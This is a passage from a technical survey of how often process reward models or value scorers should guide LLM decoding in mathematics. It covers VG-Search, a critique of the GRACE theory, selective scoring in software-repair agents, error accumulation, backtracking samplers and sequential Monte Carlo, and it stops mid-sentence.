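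Frequent scoring wastes computation without reducing accuracy when errors are independent, but it can reduce accuracy when they are systematic. Joo and Klabjan model a PRM's score as the sum of the true value, a bias and a normally distributed error. Suppose the bias adds 0.05 to the worse candidate's score, perhaps because its layout is tidier. The chance of choosing the better candidate then falls from 92 to 86 per cent when Δ is 0.2, but from 53 to 39 per cent when Δ is 0.01. A decoder that intervenes at every token would then often choose by layout. Joo and Klabjan also assume that neither the limit on the bias nor the size of the random error increases as a solution nears its end, which would be another reason to wait before intervening.

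### Block length in dialogue and in mathematics

On helpfulness and harmlessness, controlled decoding generally achieved a better trade-off between win rate and drift with longer blocks. Mudgal and colleagues did not try blocks longer than 32 tokens, because the method would then lose its efficiency advantage over best-of-N.

Their estimate of drift probably exaggerates the disadvantage of short blocks. For K candidates per block, they used an upper bound on the KL divergence:

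drift ≤ (number of blocks) × [log K − (K − 1) / K]

With four candidates, each block adds 0.64 to the estimated drift, so a 128-token reply has an estimate of 2.5 with 32-token blocks and 10.2 with 8-token blocks. The estimate is an upper bound, and the true drift with short blocks may be well below it. Four samples of a short block are often identical, and choosing among identical samples has no effect, but the estimate still rises by 0.64.

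With a fixed number of candidates, block length also controls how strongly the score steers the output, because the scorer chooses more often when blocks are shorter. In their experiment on reply length, Mudgal and colleagues fixed the number of candidates, K, at 4, 8 or 16 and varied only the block length. For each K, varying the block length gave a better trade-off between length and drift than choosing among K complete replies from a model trained with DPO.

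The result on helpfulness and harmlessness may not carry over to mathematics. Thirty-two tokens are only a line or two of algebra, so the experiment is little help in deciding whether to score every step or every third step. A courteous or evasive tone also tends to become clearer over several sentences, whereas a single token can ruin a derivation. The rest of the block then builds on the error, and if every candidate block contains such an error, the search has to keep a bad one.

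On mathematics, Chegini and Feizi found almost the opposite pattern. With their difference score, accuracy was stable for chunks of 10 and 20 tokens on GSM8K, MATH and Minerva Math, and up to 50 tokens on MATH. It fell sharply on all three when the method scored only whole solutions.

How often a score should intervene may depend largely on its type. If the score averages log-probabilities, an error counts for less in a longer chunk. A wrong sign with a log-probability of −8 contributes −0.4 to the average of a 20-token chunk, but only −0.02 to the average of a 400-token solution. By contrast, a fatal error lowers a value just as much however many tokens precede the error, which may be why Value-Guided Search did best with much longer blocks.

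The number of tokens between interventions also exaggerates the difference between these two methods, because Value-Guided Search works on much longer texts. It intervened about three times in a typical text, while Chegini and Feizi's scorer intervened about nine times per GSM8K solution. Interventions per solution may be easier to compare across tasks, though neither experiment tests this.

### Variable-Granularity Search

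Chen and colleagues studied the range between step search and best-of-N more directly. Their method, Variable-Granularity Search (VG-Search), has three settings: the number of partial solutions it keeps (B₁), the number of alternatives for each (B₂), and the number of steps between rounds of scoring (g).

1. The base model writes B₁ × B₂ candidates for the first step.
2. The PRM scores all the candidates, and the search keeps the best B₁.
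3. The base model extends each of these by g − 1 steps, without alternatives or scoring.
4. For each extended solution, the base model writes B₂ versions of the next step, and the search returns to point 2.

At g = 1, the third point disappears and the method is ordinary beam search. Chen and colleagues describe the method as equivalent to best-of-N when g covers a whole solution. That does not quite match the procedure above, which would complete only B₁ solutions independently and vary only their last step.

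In VG-Search, candidates that share a parent differ by one step, however large g is, whereas in blockwise guidance they differ over the whole block. A larger g therefore gives only candidates from different partial solutions more time to separate. The advantage of longer stretches in the noise model thus applies only partly to VG-Search, whose results mainly show how many steps the base model can safely write on its own. Chen and colleagues chose single-step alternatives to save computation and because lookahead search had performed poorly for Snell and colleagues.

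#### The cost of scoring more often

Chen and colleagues estimate computation from the number of parameters that each model uses per token. Let L be the number of steps in a solution, T the number of tokens per step, P_g and P_v the parameter counts of the base model and the scorer, and α the cost of one score, expressed in tokens:

generation = 2 · T · P_g · B₁ · (g − 1 + B₂) · L / g

scoring = 2 · α · P_v · B₁ · B₂ · L / g

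The next table applies these formulas to a solution of 12 steps, with four partial solutions and four alternatives for each.

| Steps between scores, g | Rounds | Scorer calls | Steps generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 192 | 192 |
| 2 | 6 | 96 | 120 |
| 3 | 4 | 64 | 96 |
| 4 | 3 | 48 | 84 |

Scoring every third step cuts scorer calls from 192 to 64. It also halves the amount of text the base model generates, because the model extends four solutions instead of sixteen in two out of every three steps.

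In their comparisons, Chen and colleagues set α to 1, as if scoring a candidate took no more compute than processing one token. This is too low because the PRM has to read the new step. Suppose a step has 50 tokens, the base model has 7 billion parameters and the PRM has 1.5 billion. At g = 1, scoring then takes 0.4 per cent as much compute as generation under their assumption, but 21 per cent if the PRM reads each new step once and about 140 per cent if it has to reread the entire solution every time. Their estimates therefore count the savings in generation but almost none of the savings in scoring. In their timing measurements, with an 8-billion-parameter PRM and a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, scoring took a substantial share of the running time.

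The same 12-step solution, with 600 tokens in all, shows how the main kinds of guidance differ.

| Method | Scorer calls | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS, 10 candidate tokens | 6,000 | 600 |
| Tokenwise controlled decoding | 600 | 600 |
| Blocks of 20 tokens, 16 candidates | 480 | 9,600 |
| Beam search, 4 × 4, every step | 192 | 9,600 |
| VG-Search, 4 × 4, every third step | 64 | 4,800 |
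| Best-of-16 | 16 | 9,600 |

Token-level guidance calls the scorer most often but generates only one solution. Scoring one more token also takes little computation if the scorer can reuse its work on the rest of the prefix. Controlled decoding needs one call per token because its scorer returns the values of all possible next tokens at once. With a scorer as large as the base model, it takes about as much computation as generating two solutions, far less than any of the searches. The usual argument against token-level guidance in mathematics is therefore more about accuracy than total computation, unless the scorer is slow or large.

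#### Results on MATH and AIME

Chen and colleagues tested three base models on 500 MATH problems and 90 AIME problems from three years. Two were Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the third was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general model without math-specific training. The scorers were Skywork PRMs with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. A blank line marked the end of each step.

They asked the question partly because PRM scores often change little between steps. In a preliminary measurement, more than half of the differences between scores two steps apart were under 1 per cent of the score range. They take this as evidence that scoring every step is redundant, but it could also mean that the PRM fails to detect real changes in value. The measurement also compares scores at different steps of one solution, whereas a search has to compare alternatives at the same step.

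The search results are stronger evidence. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the small PRM, scoring every step worked well at low budgets, but scoring every two to four steps was better at medium and high ones. The best setting, g = 3, had a peak accuracy on MATH about 4 points higher than g = 1. It also reached roughly 88 per cent with a quarter of the computation that g = 1 needed to reach 87.5 per cent.

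The smaller Qwen model, paired with the larger PRM, did best at g = 2 and got worse at g = 4. The Llama model, paired with the small PRM, did best on MATH when the search scored every step. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong base models need fewer checks because they can write several correct steps in a row. This is plausible, but the three models also lay out their solutions differently, so a "step" may contain more reasoning in one than in another, and only one of them was paired with the large PRM.

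Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on how often scoring was needed. Within MATH, harder problems needed more frequent scoring, and at lower budgets the two hardest levels often required g = 1 or 2 to keep at least 95 per cent of the accuracy at g = 1. On AIME, which is harder still, all three pairs of models tended to do better with less frequent scoring (g above 1) at medium and high budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that AIME rewards wider exploration, or that the PRM's step scores are less useful there. The noise model fits the second explanation, since small differences in score help little when the scorer is unreliable, and any bias does more damage.

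They also compared ways to use the saved computation. At high compute budgets, scoring every second step with the 7-billion-parameter PRM beat scoring every step with the 1.5-billion-parameter one, but it did worse at low budgets. Adding more alternatives per solution helped much less.

#### Choosing the interval for each problem

Since no single interval was best, Chen and colleagues chose the interval g separately for each difficulty level and budget. One version saves computation by using the largest g that is at least as accurate as g = 1. The other uses the most accurate g. The table shows the percentage of MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved with the second version, with the computation saved compared with beam search in brackets. DVTS (Diverse Verifier Tree Search) is a variant of beam search that explores more varied solutions.

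| Solutions per problem | Beam search | DVTS | Best-of-N | VG-Search, g tuned on other problems | VG-Search, g chosen on the test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 90.1 (49%) | 90.1 (51%) |
| 128 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 90.1 (49%) | 90.6 (33%) |
| 256 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 87.2 | 90.4 (41%) | 90.8 (53%) |

Chen and colleagues report gains of up to 3.1 points over beam search, at 64 solutions, and 3.6 points over best-of-N, at 256 solutions, with over 52 per cent less computation. The 3.6-point gain and the 52 per cent reduction depend on choosing g on the test problems. When g comes from a separate set of 250 problems, the gain over beam search holds, but the gain over best-of-N falls to 3.2 points and the reduction in computation to 41 per cent.

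The comparison with DVTS is less favourable to VG-Search, which leads by 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9 points with separate tuning, while each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The best-of-N results may also understate that method, because Chen and colleagues used majority voting for every strategy, so the PRM may have had little influence on the choice among independent solutions.

The savings are more convincing than the gains in accuracy, but as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, most of them come from extending fewer solutions between rounds rather than from using the scorer less. The adaptive comparison does not include a beam search that scores every step but keeps fewer alternatives, which would also generate less text. The method also needs to know a problem's difficulty in advance. MATH labels its problems by level, but a new problem would require an estimate.

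### A theory of the best interval

*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) gives a mathematical rule for choosing the granularity. Its theory, GRACE, and its algorithm, GRACE-Adapt, are unrelated to the 2023 method called GRACE. Its granularity g ranges from 0 (one score per solution) to 1 (a score at every step), the opposite direction to g in VG-Search.

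In their model, finer scoring costs more. If a solution costs C_gen to write and c₀ + c₁ · g to score, a budget of C pays for

N(g) = C / (C_gen + c₀ + c₁ · g)

solutions. If writing a solution and giving it one score cost 10 units, and scoring every step costs another 10, a budget of 160 pays for 16 solutions with coarse scoring or 8 with fine scoring. Krasniqi and colleagues also assume that the scorer becomes more accurate as g rises. The best g then balances more reliable selection against fewer solutions to select from.

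Their main theorem states that coarse scoring is better below a critical budget and fine scoring is better above it. They add that the critical budget is lower for harder problems.

The mathematics does not support these conclusions. The theory starts from this formula for the chance of success, where δ is the chance that a single solution is correct and P_sel the chance that the scorer picks out a correct one:

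F = 1 − (1 − δ)^N · (1 − P_sel)

The method fails if all N solutions are wrong or if the selection fails, but under this formula it fails only if both happen. With one solution that is correct half the time and a P_sel of 0.8, the formula gives a 90 per cent chance of success, although the true chance is 50 per cent.

The critical budget has a similar problem because it is proportional to the difference in accuracy between fine and coarse scoring, so it falls to zero as that difference disappears. Fine scoring would then be the better choice at every budget, even though it uses more compute and is no more accurate. The claim about difficulty is also reversed, because Krasniqi and colleagues call δ the difficulty but define it as the chance of success. A critical budget that falls as δ rises is therefore lower for easier problems.

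Their algorithm does not test intervention during generation either, because it scores solutions only after the base model has written them. It estimates a problem's difficulty, chooses the scoring granularity g, generates N complete solutions, scores each one at that granularity and returns the best. Changing g only changes how closely the scorer examines each solution.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, GRACE-Adapt solved 78.5 per cent of 500 MATH problems, compared with 76.1 for beam search and 73.8 for best-of-N. On GSM8K, it solved 91.8 per cent, compared with 90.4 for beam search. On AIME, it led by 36.7 to 33.3 per cent, a difference of one problem out of 30. The most direct test of the theorem divides the MATH problems by difficulty and budget.

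| Method | Easy, 4 solutions | Easy, 32 solutions | Hard, 4 solutions | Hard, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, outcome reward model | 88.3 | 89.7 | 41.2 | 55.4 |
| Beam search, PRM | 85.7 | 87.4 | 43.8 | 63.1 |

In the results of Krasniqi and colleagues, fine scoring is better at the high budget only on hard problems, although they claim this for both levels of difficulty. On easy problems, best-of-N leads by 2.6 points at the low budget and 2.3 at the high one. A larger budget never changes which method is ahead, so the table does not show the transition that the theorem predicts. The results fit a simpler pattern, similar to what Snell and colleagues found, in which step guidance helps only on hard problems. The two rows also use different scorers, so the frequency of scoring may not explain the difference between them.

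Krasniqi and colleagues predict from theory that a larger budget favours finer scoring, but Chen and colleagues found in their VG-Search experiments that it usually favoured coarser scoring. The VG-Search result deserves more weight because Chen and colleagues changed the scoring interval during generation while keeping the base model and scorer the same.

### Scoring only some of the steps

A fixed interval applies the same schedule to routine and decisive steps. The alternative is to decide at each step whether a comparison is worth the compute. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) limits the expected number of calls to a compute-intensive checker. Rules that take little compute first reject steps that break explicit constraints, such as a known value of a variable. The checker then judges a selection of the remaining steps, mainly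 where there are many possible continuations.

The best evidence for selective scoring comes from *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that repair software by inspecting files, editing code and running tests. A small scorer with 4 billion parameters first rates the action the agent proposes. If the rating is above a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, it proposes alternatives, and the scorer chooses among them. The table gives the percentage of 500 repair tasks solved with two models, and the cost relative to an agent without a scorer.

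| Use of the scorer | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 1.00 | 72.6 | 1.00 |
| Every step, agent's own model as scorer | 75.3 | 3.35 | 72.7 | 3.99 |
| Every step, untrained small scorer | 76.4 | 2.26 | 72.5 | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, trained small scorer | 77.2 | 1.09 | 74.3 | 1.13 |

The selective method compared alternatives at fewer than 4 per cent of steps. Its gains of 1.7 points are modest, since results varied by about a point between runs, and the compute figures leave out the small scorer. But scoring every step took two to four times as much compute as using no scorer and brought little or no improvement.

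The scorers in the table differ in how they were trained as well as how often they intervene. In a cleaner comparison on 202 of the tasks, Zou and colleagues changed only the threshold of one trained scorer. The agent solved 72.3 per cent of these tasks when it compared alternatives at 0.5 per cent of steps, 67.2 per cent when it compared them at every step, and 68.5 per cent without a scorer. Intervening at every step seems to have cancelled the scorer's benefit and may have done some harm, although several results on this subset varied by two to four points between runs.

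Zou and colleagues suggest that, at most steps, the scorer has to judge smaller differences than those it learned to recognise, which fits the noise model. They had removed near-duplicates from its training data, so it learned from clearly different actions. During a repair, all the alternatives come from the same agent and may differ only slightly.

In single runs, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.0 per cent of tasks when alternatives were compared at every fifth step, slightly below the unguided average. It solved 76.6 per cent when they were compared only in the closing phase, about 4 per cent of steps. These differences are small, but they suggest that it matters which steps are scored as well as how many.

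The decisive steps of a derivation may come elsewhere, for example near the beginning, where a substitution is chosen and scorers are usually least reliable. AdaptiveStep, which scores only at uncertain tokens, comes closest to selective scoring in mathematics, but its experiments do not compare scoring frequencies with the same scorer. VG-Search keeps the same interval throughout a problem, and Chen and colleagues leave varying it between steps to later work.

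## Whether small scoring errors add up over a long derivation

A prefix scorer can be nearly right at every prefix and still guide a long text badly. Token-level guidance uses the scorer hundreds of times in one derivation. Each use changes the next-token probabilities a little, and these changes can multiply. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this error amplification with two small examples and proposes a decoding method that corrects it. The examples use strings of letters and digits, so they don't show whether a derivation would fail in the same way.

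### A score that is 10 per cent too high

Suppose the base model writes only the letters a, b and c, each with probability 1/3, and a text earns a reward of 1 if it contains no c and 0 otherwise. A prefix without a c has value (2/3)ⁿ, where n is the number of letters still to come, and a prefix with a c has value 0. With exact values, the conditioning rule never produces a c and makes a and b equally likely.

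If the scorer multiplies the exact value by 1 + ε after an a and returns the exact value otherwise, the probability of writing an a rises from 1/2 to (1 + ε) / (2 + ε), which is 52.4 per cent for ε = 0.1.

| Length of text | Expected number of a's, exact scores | Expected number of a's, inflated scores | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 210 | 10 | 0.37 |
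| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the random variation in the count grows only with the square root of the length. At 400 letters the surplus is about as large as the random variation, and at 10,000 letters the count is almost always enough to tell which scorer guided the text.

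Every text in both columns is free of c and earns the full reward, so the answers are right even though the distribution is wrong. Similarly, a scorer for derivations might slightly overrate one notation, and long solutions would then use that notation too often but be no less correct. This matters to someone who wants a representative sample of correct solutions, but *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that one good sample is enough for a mathematical proof.

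When the scorer's error is a percentage of the true value, the solution stays correct, because a dead end has a value of zero and still scores zero. Learned scorers, however, rarely return exactly zero for a dead end. Suppose that 20 per cent of the steps a base model proposes are fatal, and that the scorer returns 0.5 for sound prefixes and 0.05 for ruined ones. The conditioning rule then picks a fatal step 2.4 per cent of the time. A ten-step solution has a 78 per cent chance of staying sound, and a hundred-step solution has an 8 per cent chance. Small errors do add up to wrong answers in this example, although guidance is still far better than none. Keeping the best-scoring of several candidates would avoid most of these mistakes, because the scorer ranks sound steps above fatal ones.

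Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee a useful result if the only assumption is a limit on this kind of absolute error. This is a problem for value models trained on squared error, which measures absolute differences and barely penalises a score of 0.05 where the true value is 0.

### A score that lags one token behind

In the other example, the base model writes 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. At the chosen strength of guidance, the ideal steered model writes a 1 with 73 per cent probability. The scorer, however, gives each prefix the exact value of the prefix one token shorter. Both candidates for the next token therefore get the same score, and guidance has no effect. A text of 400 digits contains about 200 ones instead of 292, so this error does reduce the reward. No score is wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, though an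 error of that size is not tiny.

Such a lag could easily occur in a derivation. After "2x = 10", the base model might mistakenly write a minus sign, and the score might not drop until the next token is added. By then every candidate token follows the same minus sign and gets the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't affect which one is chosen.

Scoring whole lines reduces both problems. With a one-token lag, the scorer misses only the last token of a 20-token line. In the letter example, the inflated score would distort only the last letter of each 20-letter block if the decoder could sample blocks exactly in proportion to their scores. The expected surplus in 400 letters would fall from 9.5 to about 0.5. The accumulated error therefore depends more on how many times the decoder uses the scorer than on the number of tokens in the text.

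### When the errors cancel

Let S be the learned score and M(prefix) the average score one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

M(prefix) = Σ p(z) · S(prefix, z)

The conditioning rule writes z with probability p(z) · S(prefix, z) / M(prefix). If M(prefix) equals S(prefix) at every prefix, the intermediate scores cancel over a whole text, just as exact values do, and only the ends remain:

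probability of the text = p(text) · S(text) / S(prompt)

When the scores are the exact values of some goal, even if that goal is not the intended one, the decoder samples exactly from the target defined by the final scores. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not grow with length in this case. For example, a scorer might give the exact probability that the base model will finish correctly within one page. It would unfairly penalise long solutions, but even after a thousand tokens the penalty would be no larger than that definition implies.

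The inflated letter scores break this condition. After an a, the score is 1.10 times its true value, but the average score one letter later is 1.05 times its true value. After a b, the two factors are 1.00 and 1.05. These mismatches multiply over the text, so a 400-letter text with 220 a's is about four times as likely as it should be, and one with 180 a's is about a tenth as likely as it should be.

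CD-Q, one of the training methods for controlled decoding, directly trains each score to match the average score one token later. Ordinary regression on final rewards meets this condition only if the scorer becomes exact. Some other scorers meet it by construction, such as those that divide the probability a fine-tuned model gives to a prefix by the probability the base model gives to it. The average ratio one token later then always equals the current ratio, and guidance reproduces the fine-tuned model. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains why such implicit scorers have seemed better than explicitly trained ones at token-level guidance.

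Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, use the mismatch to measure scorer quality. Their measure, the Bellman error, is at most ε if S(prefix) and M(prefix) never differ by more than a factor of 1 + ε. After T uses of the scorer, the total variation distance from the target is then at most 2Tε. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 requires a Bellman error below 0.4 per cent for a 12-step derivation, and below 0.01 per cent for a 600-token derivation scored at each token. No trained scorer is likely to meet the second requirement at every prefix. But 2Tε is an upper bound, and in the letter example the distance grows much more slowly.

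### A decoder that can erase

The lagging score contains useful information that arrives one token too late. A decoder that could erase that token could still use the information. Rohatgi and colleagues propose a method based on this idea, called value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking (VGB). It adapts a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 for sampling combinatorial objects. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB is a special case of a Markov chain with rewinding, a random process that can return to earlier states.

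VGB treats all possible prefixes as nodes in a tree and walks between neighbours. At each step, it stays at the current prefix with probability 1/2, which the proof requires so that the walk converges. Otherwise, it either adds a token z, with weight p(z) · S(prefix, z), or erases the last token, with weight S(prefix), choosing among these moves with probability proportional to their weights.

Suppose the correct line is 2x = 10 + 2, but the prefix ends in "2x = 10 −" and the scorer still returns 0.8 because it lags. The base model gives a probability of 0.9 to "2" and 0.1 to an opening bracket. The score drops to 0.1 after "2" but stays at 0.8 after the bracket, since 10 − (−2) would also be correct.

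| Move | Weight | Probability, if the walk moves |
|---|---|---|
| Erase "−" | 0.8 | 82.5% |
| Add "2" | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 9.3% |
| Add "(" | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 8.2% |

Ordinary token-level guidance has only the last two options and writes the false line 53 per cent of the time. VGB usually erases the sign, because the prefix scores high compared with its possible continuations. With exact scores, the weight for erasing would equal the combined weight for adding, so the walk would go backwards as often as forwards.

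The walk corrects errors because its forward and backward moves balance in the long run. Suppose it visits each prefix in proportion to the prefix's base probability times the sum of the weights above. The flow from a prefix to a longer one is then p(longer prefix) · S(longer prefix), and so is the flow back, so these proportions persist. Nothing can follow a complete answer, so its long-run share is proportional to p(answer) · S(answer). If S is the true reward for complete answers, the walk reaches them in exactly the right proportions, and poor intermediate scores only slow it down.

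The main guarantee requires that the exact reward of complete answers be available and that every intermediate score be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. After roughly H² · (1 + ε)⁴ moves, where H is the number of pieces in a full answer, the walk is close to its long-run distribution. It is then at a complete answer with probability at least 1 / (8(1 + ε)H), and if it isn't, it must be run again. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total work grows as H³, or as H² with a refinement. H² is 144 for a derivation of 12 steps and 360,000 for one of 600 tokens.

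A proof assistant could supply the exact final reward, but when the answer to an exercise is unknown, the decoder has only a learned estimate. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee that doesn't require the exact reward, but it limits errors only on average over good answers. With 12 steps, average errors of about 10 per cent and a failure probability of 10 per cent, this guarantee still allows a typical good answer to be about 7,000 times rarer than it should be.

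Zhu and Lu show that if the Bellman error can be as large as ε, every method needs time of the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3) on the worst problems. For an error of 5 per cent, this factor is 1.5 when T is 12 steps and about 300 million when T is 600 tokens. This is compatible with VGB's guarantee, which requires each score to stay close to the true value. A bound on the Bellman error limits only the mismatch between neighbouring prefixes, and small mismatches can accumulate until an early score is far from the true value.

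### Brackets and test cases

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB with trained scorers, stopping the walk at the first complete answer to save time. On the letter task, VGB matched the target distribution more closely than token-level guidance did, and its advantage grew with length.

The bracket task used a small transformer that had learned to write balanced strings of 32 round and square brackets, mostly square. Each bracket must be closed with the right type and in the right order, so an early choice can constrain a much later one. The transformer was far less reliable after unusual prefixes with many round brackets. When the string began with 16 round brackets, no setting of two blockwise methods beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity.

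For the Python task, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. The researchers kept 1,000 valid test cases from each method and compared their distribution with the target. The error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for token-level guidance, a difference of about two standard errors. The methods hardly differed in the types of object they tested or in the share of distinct test cases.

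Most of these measurements concern diversity and distribution, so they don't establish whether VGB would find more proofs. An artificial task about parity (whether a count is odd or even) is closer to finding proofs. The value is hard to learn at many positions and easy at others, so useful feedback arrives late. VGB found a correct output in less time than token-level guidance, and the difference grew with length. None of the tasks involved mathematics, and Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits largely required extra computation.

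Botta and colleagues had earlier studied a simpler form of erasing. Their theory assumes a perfect checker, which detects whether a partial string has any correct completion. Suppose the only acceptable output is a string of D zeros and the base model writes 0 and 1 at random. Generating whole strings until one is right takes 2ᴰ · D calls to the base model on average, while checking each token takes 2D. For D = 32, that is about 137 billion calls against 64. This saving depends on the checker never making a mistake. The method also only has to produce an acceptable string, so it can distort how often each one appears. If a string of three random binary digits must contain a 0, for example, checking each token produces 110 a quarter of the time, when the correct frequency is one seventh.

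With an imperfect checker, their decoder may erase a fixed number of tokens when the checker rejects a prefix. It replaces them with the base model's most likely tokens and then continues as before. To find out how many tokens to erase, the researchers collected bracket prefixes where their transformer had got the next token wrong, forced one erasure there and let the transformer finish the string.

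| Tokens erased | Share of strings completed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 0.331 |
| 1 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.790 |

Regenerating only the last token helped very little. Botta and colleagues attribute the mistakes to unusual prefixes, which a longer erasure replaces with more familiar text. A contradiction in a derivation may likewise originate several lines before it appears. With a trained checker instead of forced erasure, and up to four erasures of six tokens each, accuracy at these prefixes reached 0.921.

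The researchers had chosen these prefixes because the transformer failed on them, so the gains are weak evidence about typical prompts. On 10,000 new but still unusual prefixes, erasing reduced the number of wrong completions from 240 (2.4 per cent) to 179 (1.8 per cent).

CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model for programming, also wrote test cases for an append function. The share of requested test cases that were both correct and distinct was 0.714 with erasing and 0.660 without. A random checker with the same settings reached 0.663, which suggests that the gain came from the trained checker's predictions and not from rewriting alone. The standard errors are 0.011 with the trained checker, 0.042 without erasing and 0.027 with the random checker, so neither comparison is conclusive. Erasing also worked better when it required very high confidence that a prefix was wrong; with the ordinary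 threshold of 0.5, the share fell to 0.676.

### Resampling a population of solutions

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects errors by keeping many partial solutions at once. After each round of generation, it draws a new set from the current one, with replacement, choosing each partial solution with probability proportional to its weight. Those with high weights tend to be copied several times, and those with low weights tend to disappear. A low-weight solution can still survive, however, whereas beam search always discards the lowest-scoring prefixes.

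If only one of 40 prefixes is sound and it has half the average weight, it survives a round of independent draws about 40 per cent of the time. A beam search that keeps the better half would probably drop it. But independent draws also eliminate a prefix of average weight 36 per cent of the time by chance.

Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, applied the method to mathematics, building on *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024). "Twisted" means that a function of the prefix, here based on its value, directs the resampling before the final reward is known. The weight of a partial solution after a new step is

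weight = √( V(after the step) / V(before the step) )

The division keeps the search from rewarding a good opening again after earlier rounds have counted its value. The square root makes the weights vary less when the base model proposes the steps. Suppose 40 solutions all have a value of 0.5, and a new step raises half of them to 0.8 and lowers the other half to 0.2. The better half gets about 27 of the 40 places in the next population with the square root, and 32 without it.

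Over a complete solution, the weights again cancel to leave only the final reward, so certain weighted totals, such as the total weight of the solutions that reach a given answer, are correct on average even if the intermediate scores are wrong. This requires the true final reward, but on a new problem a learned score has to replace it. Being correct on average also helps little if the few solutions in one run all continue from the same overrated opening.

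Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models and trained a value model for each. They resampled solutions in groups of 40 at step boundaries, at most five times per solution and never within the first 50 tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by a vote among 240 solutions. These percentages are useful only for comparing methods. The weighted vote in the second row uses the better of two PRMs in each column.

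| Method | GSM8K, Llemma | MATH-500, Llemma | GSM8K, DeepSeek | MATH-500, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent solutions, majority vote | 72.5 | 41.2 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Independent solutions, PRM-weighted vote | 79.2 | 43.6 | 89.5 | 55.2 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, majority vote | 78.1 | 44.2 | 89.5 | 55.6 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, weighted vote | 80.4 | 46.4 | 91.7 | 60.8 |

The two majority votes give the cleanest comparison because neither uses a scorer to choose the answer. Resampling improved the result by 2.8 to 5.6 points. In the last row, the value model both guides the solutions and weights the votes, so part of the further gain may come from a better final scorer. Feng and colleagues also compared ways of setting the weights on MATH-500 with Llemma. Guiding with step-correctness scores did not help, and values learned from another model's completions worked less well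 than values learned from the model's own. Using the square root of the value worked better than using the value itself.

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, used an existing PRM instead of training a value model. They argue that searching for the highest score tends to find the scorer's mistakes, while random resampling relies only partly on the score. Their method, particle filtering, scores each partial solution and copies it with probability proportional to exp(score). As written, with scores between 0 and 1, the guidance is gentle: the best partial solution is at most 2.7 times as likely to be copied as the worst. But the method doesn't divide by the previous score, so an opening that the PRM consistently overrates is more likely to be copied in every round.

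All results below use 64 solutions and the 7-billion-parameter PRM from the "Lessons" study. The figures are percentages of MATH-500 problems solved.

| Base model | One greedy solution | Weighted best-of-N | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

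Particle filtering led in every row, clearly with the Llama models and by 2 points or less with the Qwen models. On AIME 2024, its lead over DVTS was one or two problems out of 30. Puri and colleagues claim that it needs between a quarter and a sixteenth of the budget of the next-best method. With the larger Llama model, for instance, 8 solutions from particle filtering matched 128 from DVTS. Part of the lead may come from having the PRM give one score to the whole partial answer, which worked better in their tests than combining separate step scores.

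These results complicate the case for scoring only finished solutions. Cinquin and colleagues used the same PRM and 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and none of their tree searches beat best-of-8. Their comparison did not include sequential Monte Carlo, which beat weighted best-of-N by only 2.4 points with that model.

Theory gives limited support for such small populations. Zhu and Lu prove that the number of partial solutions needed grows only polynomially with the length of the derivation if the Bellman error shrinks in proportion to 1/T. But for a 12-step derivation in which no step more than doubles or halves the score and the Bellman error is 1 per cent, their bound requires about 7,400 partial solutions to come within a total variation distance of 0.1, compared with the 40 or 64 in these experiments. The bound also excludes steps that reduce the score to zero, which are the fatal mistakes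 that a derivation most needs to avoid. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026), which extends VGB to continuous outputs, reports that in practice sequential Monte Carlo kept a distorted distribution when scorer errors were large, while the VGB variant recovered the target after enough rounds of revision.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, keep the randomness but make the solutions independent. The base model proposes one step at a time, and the method accepts it with probability

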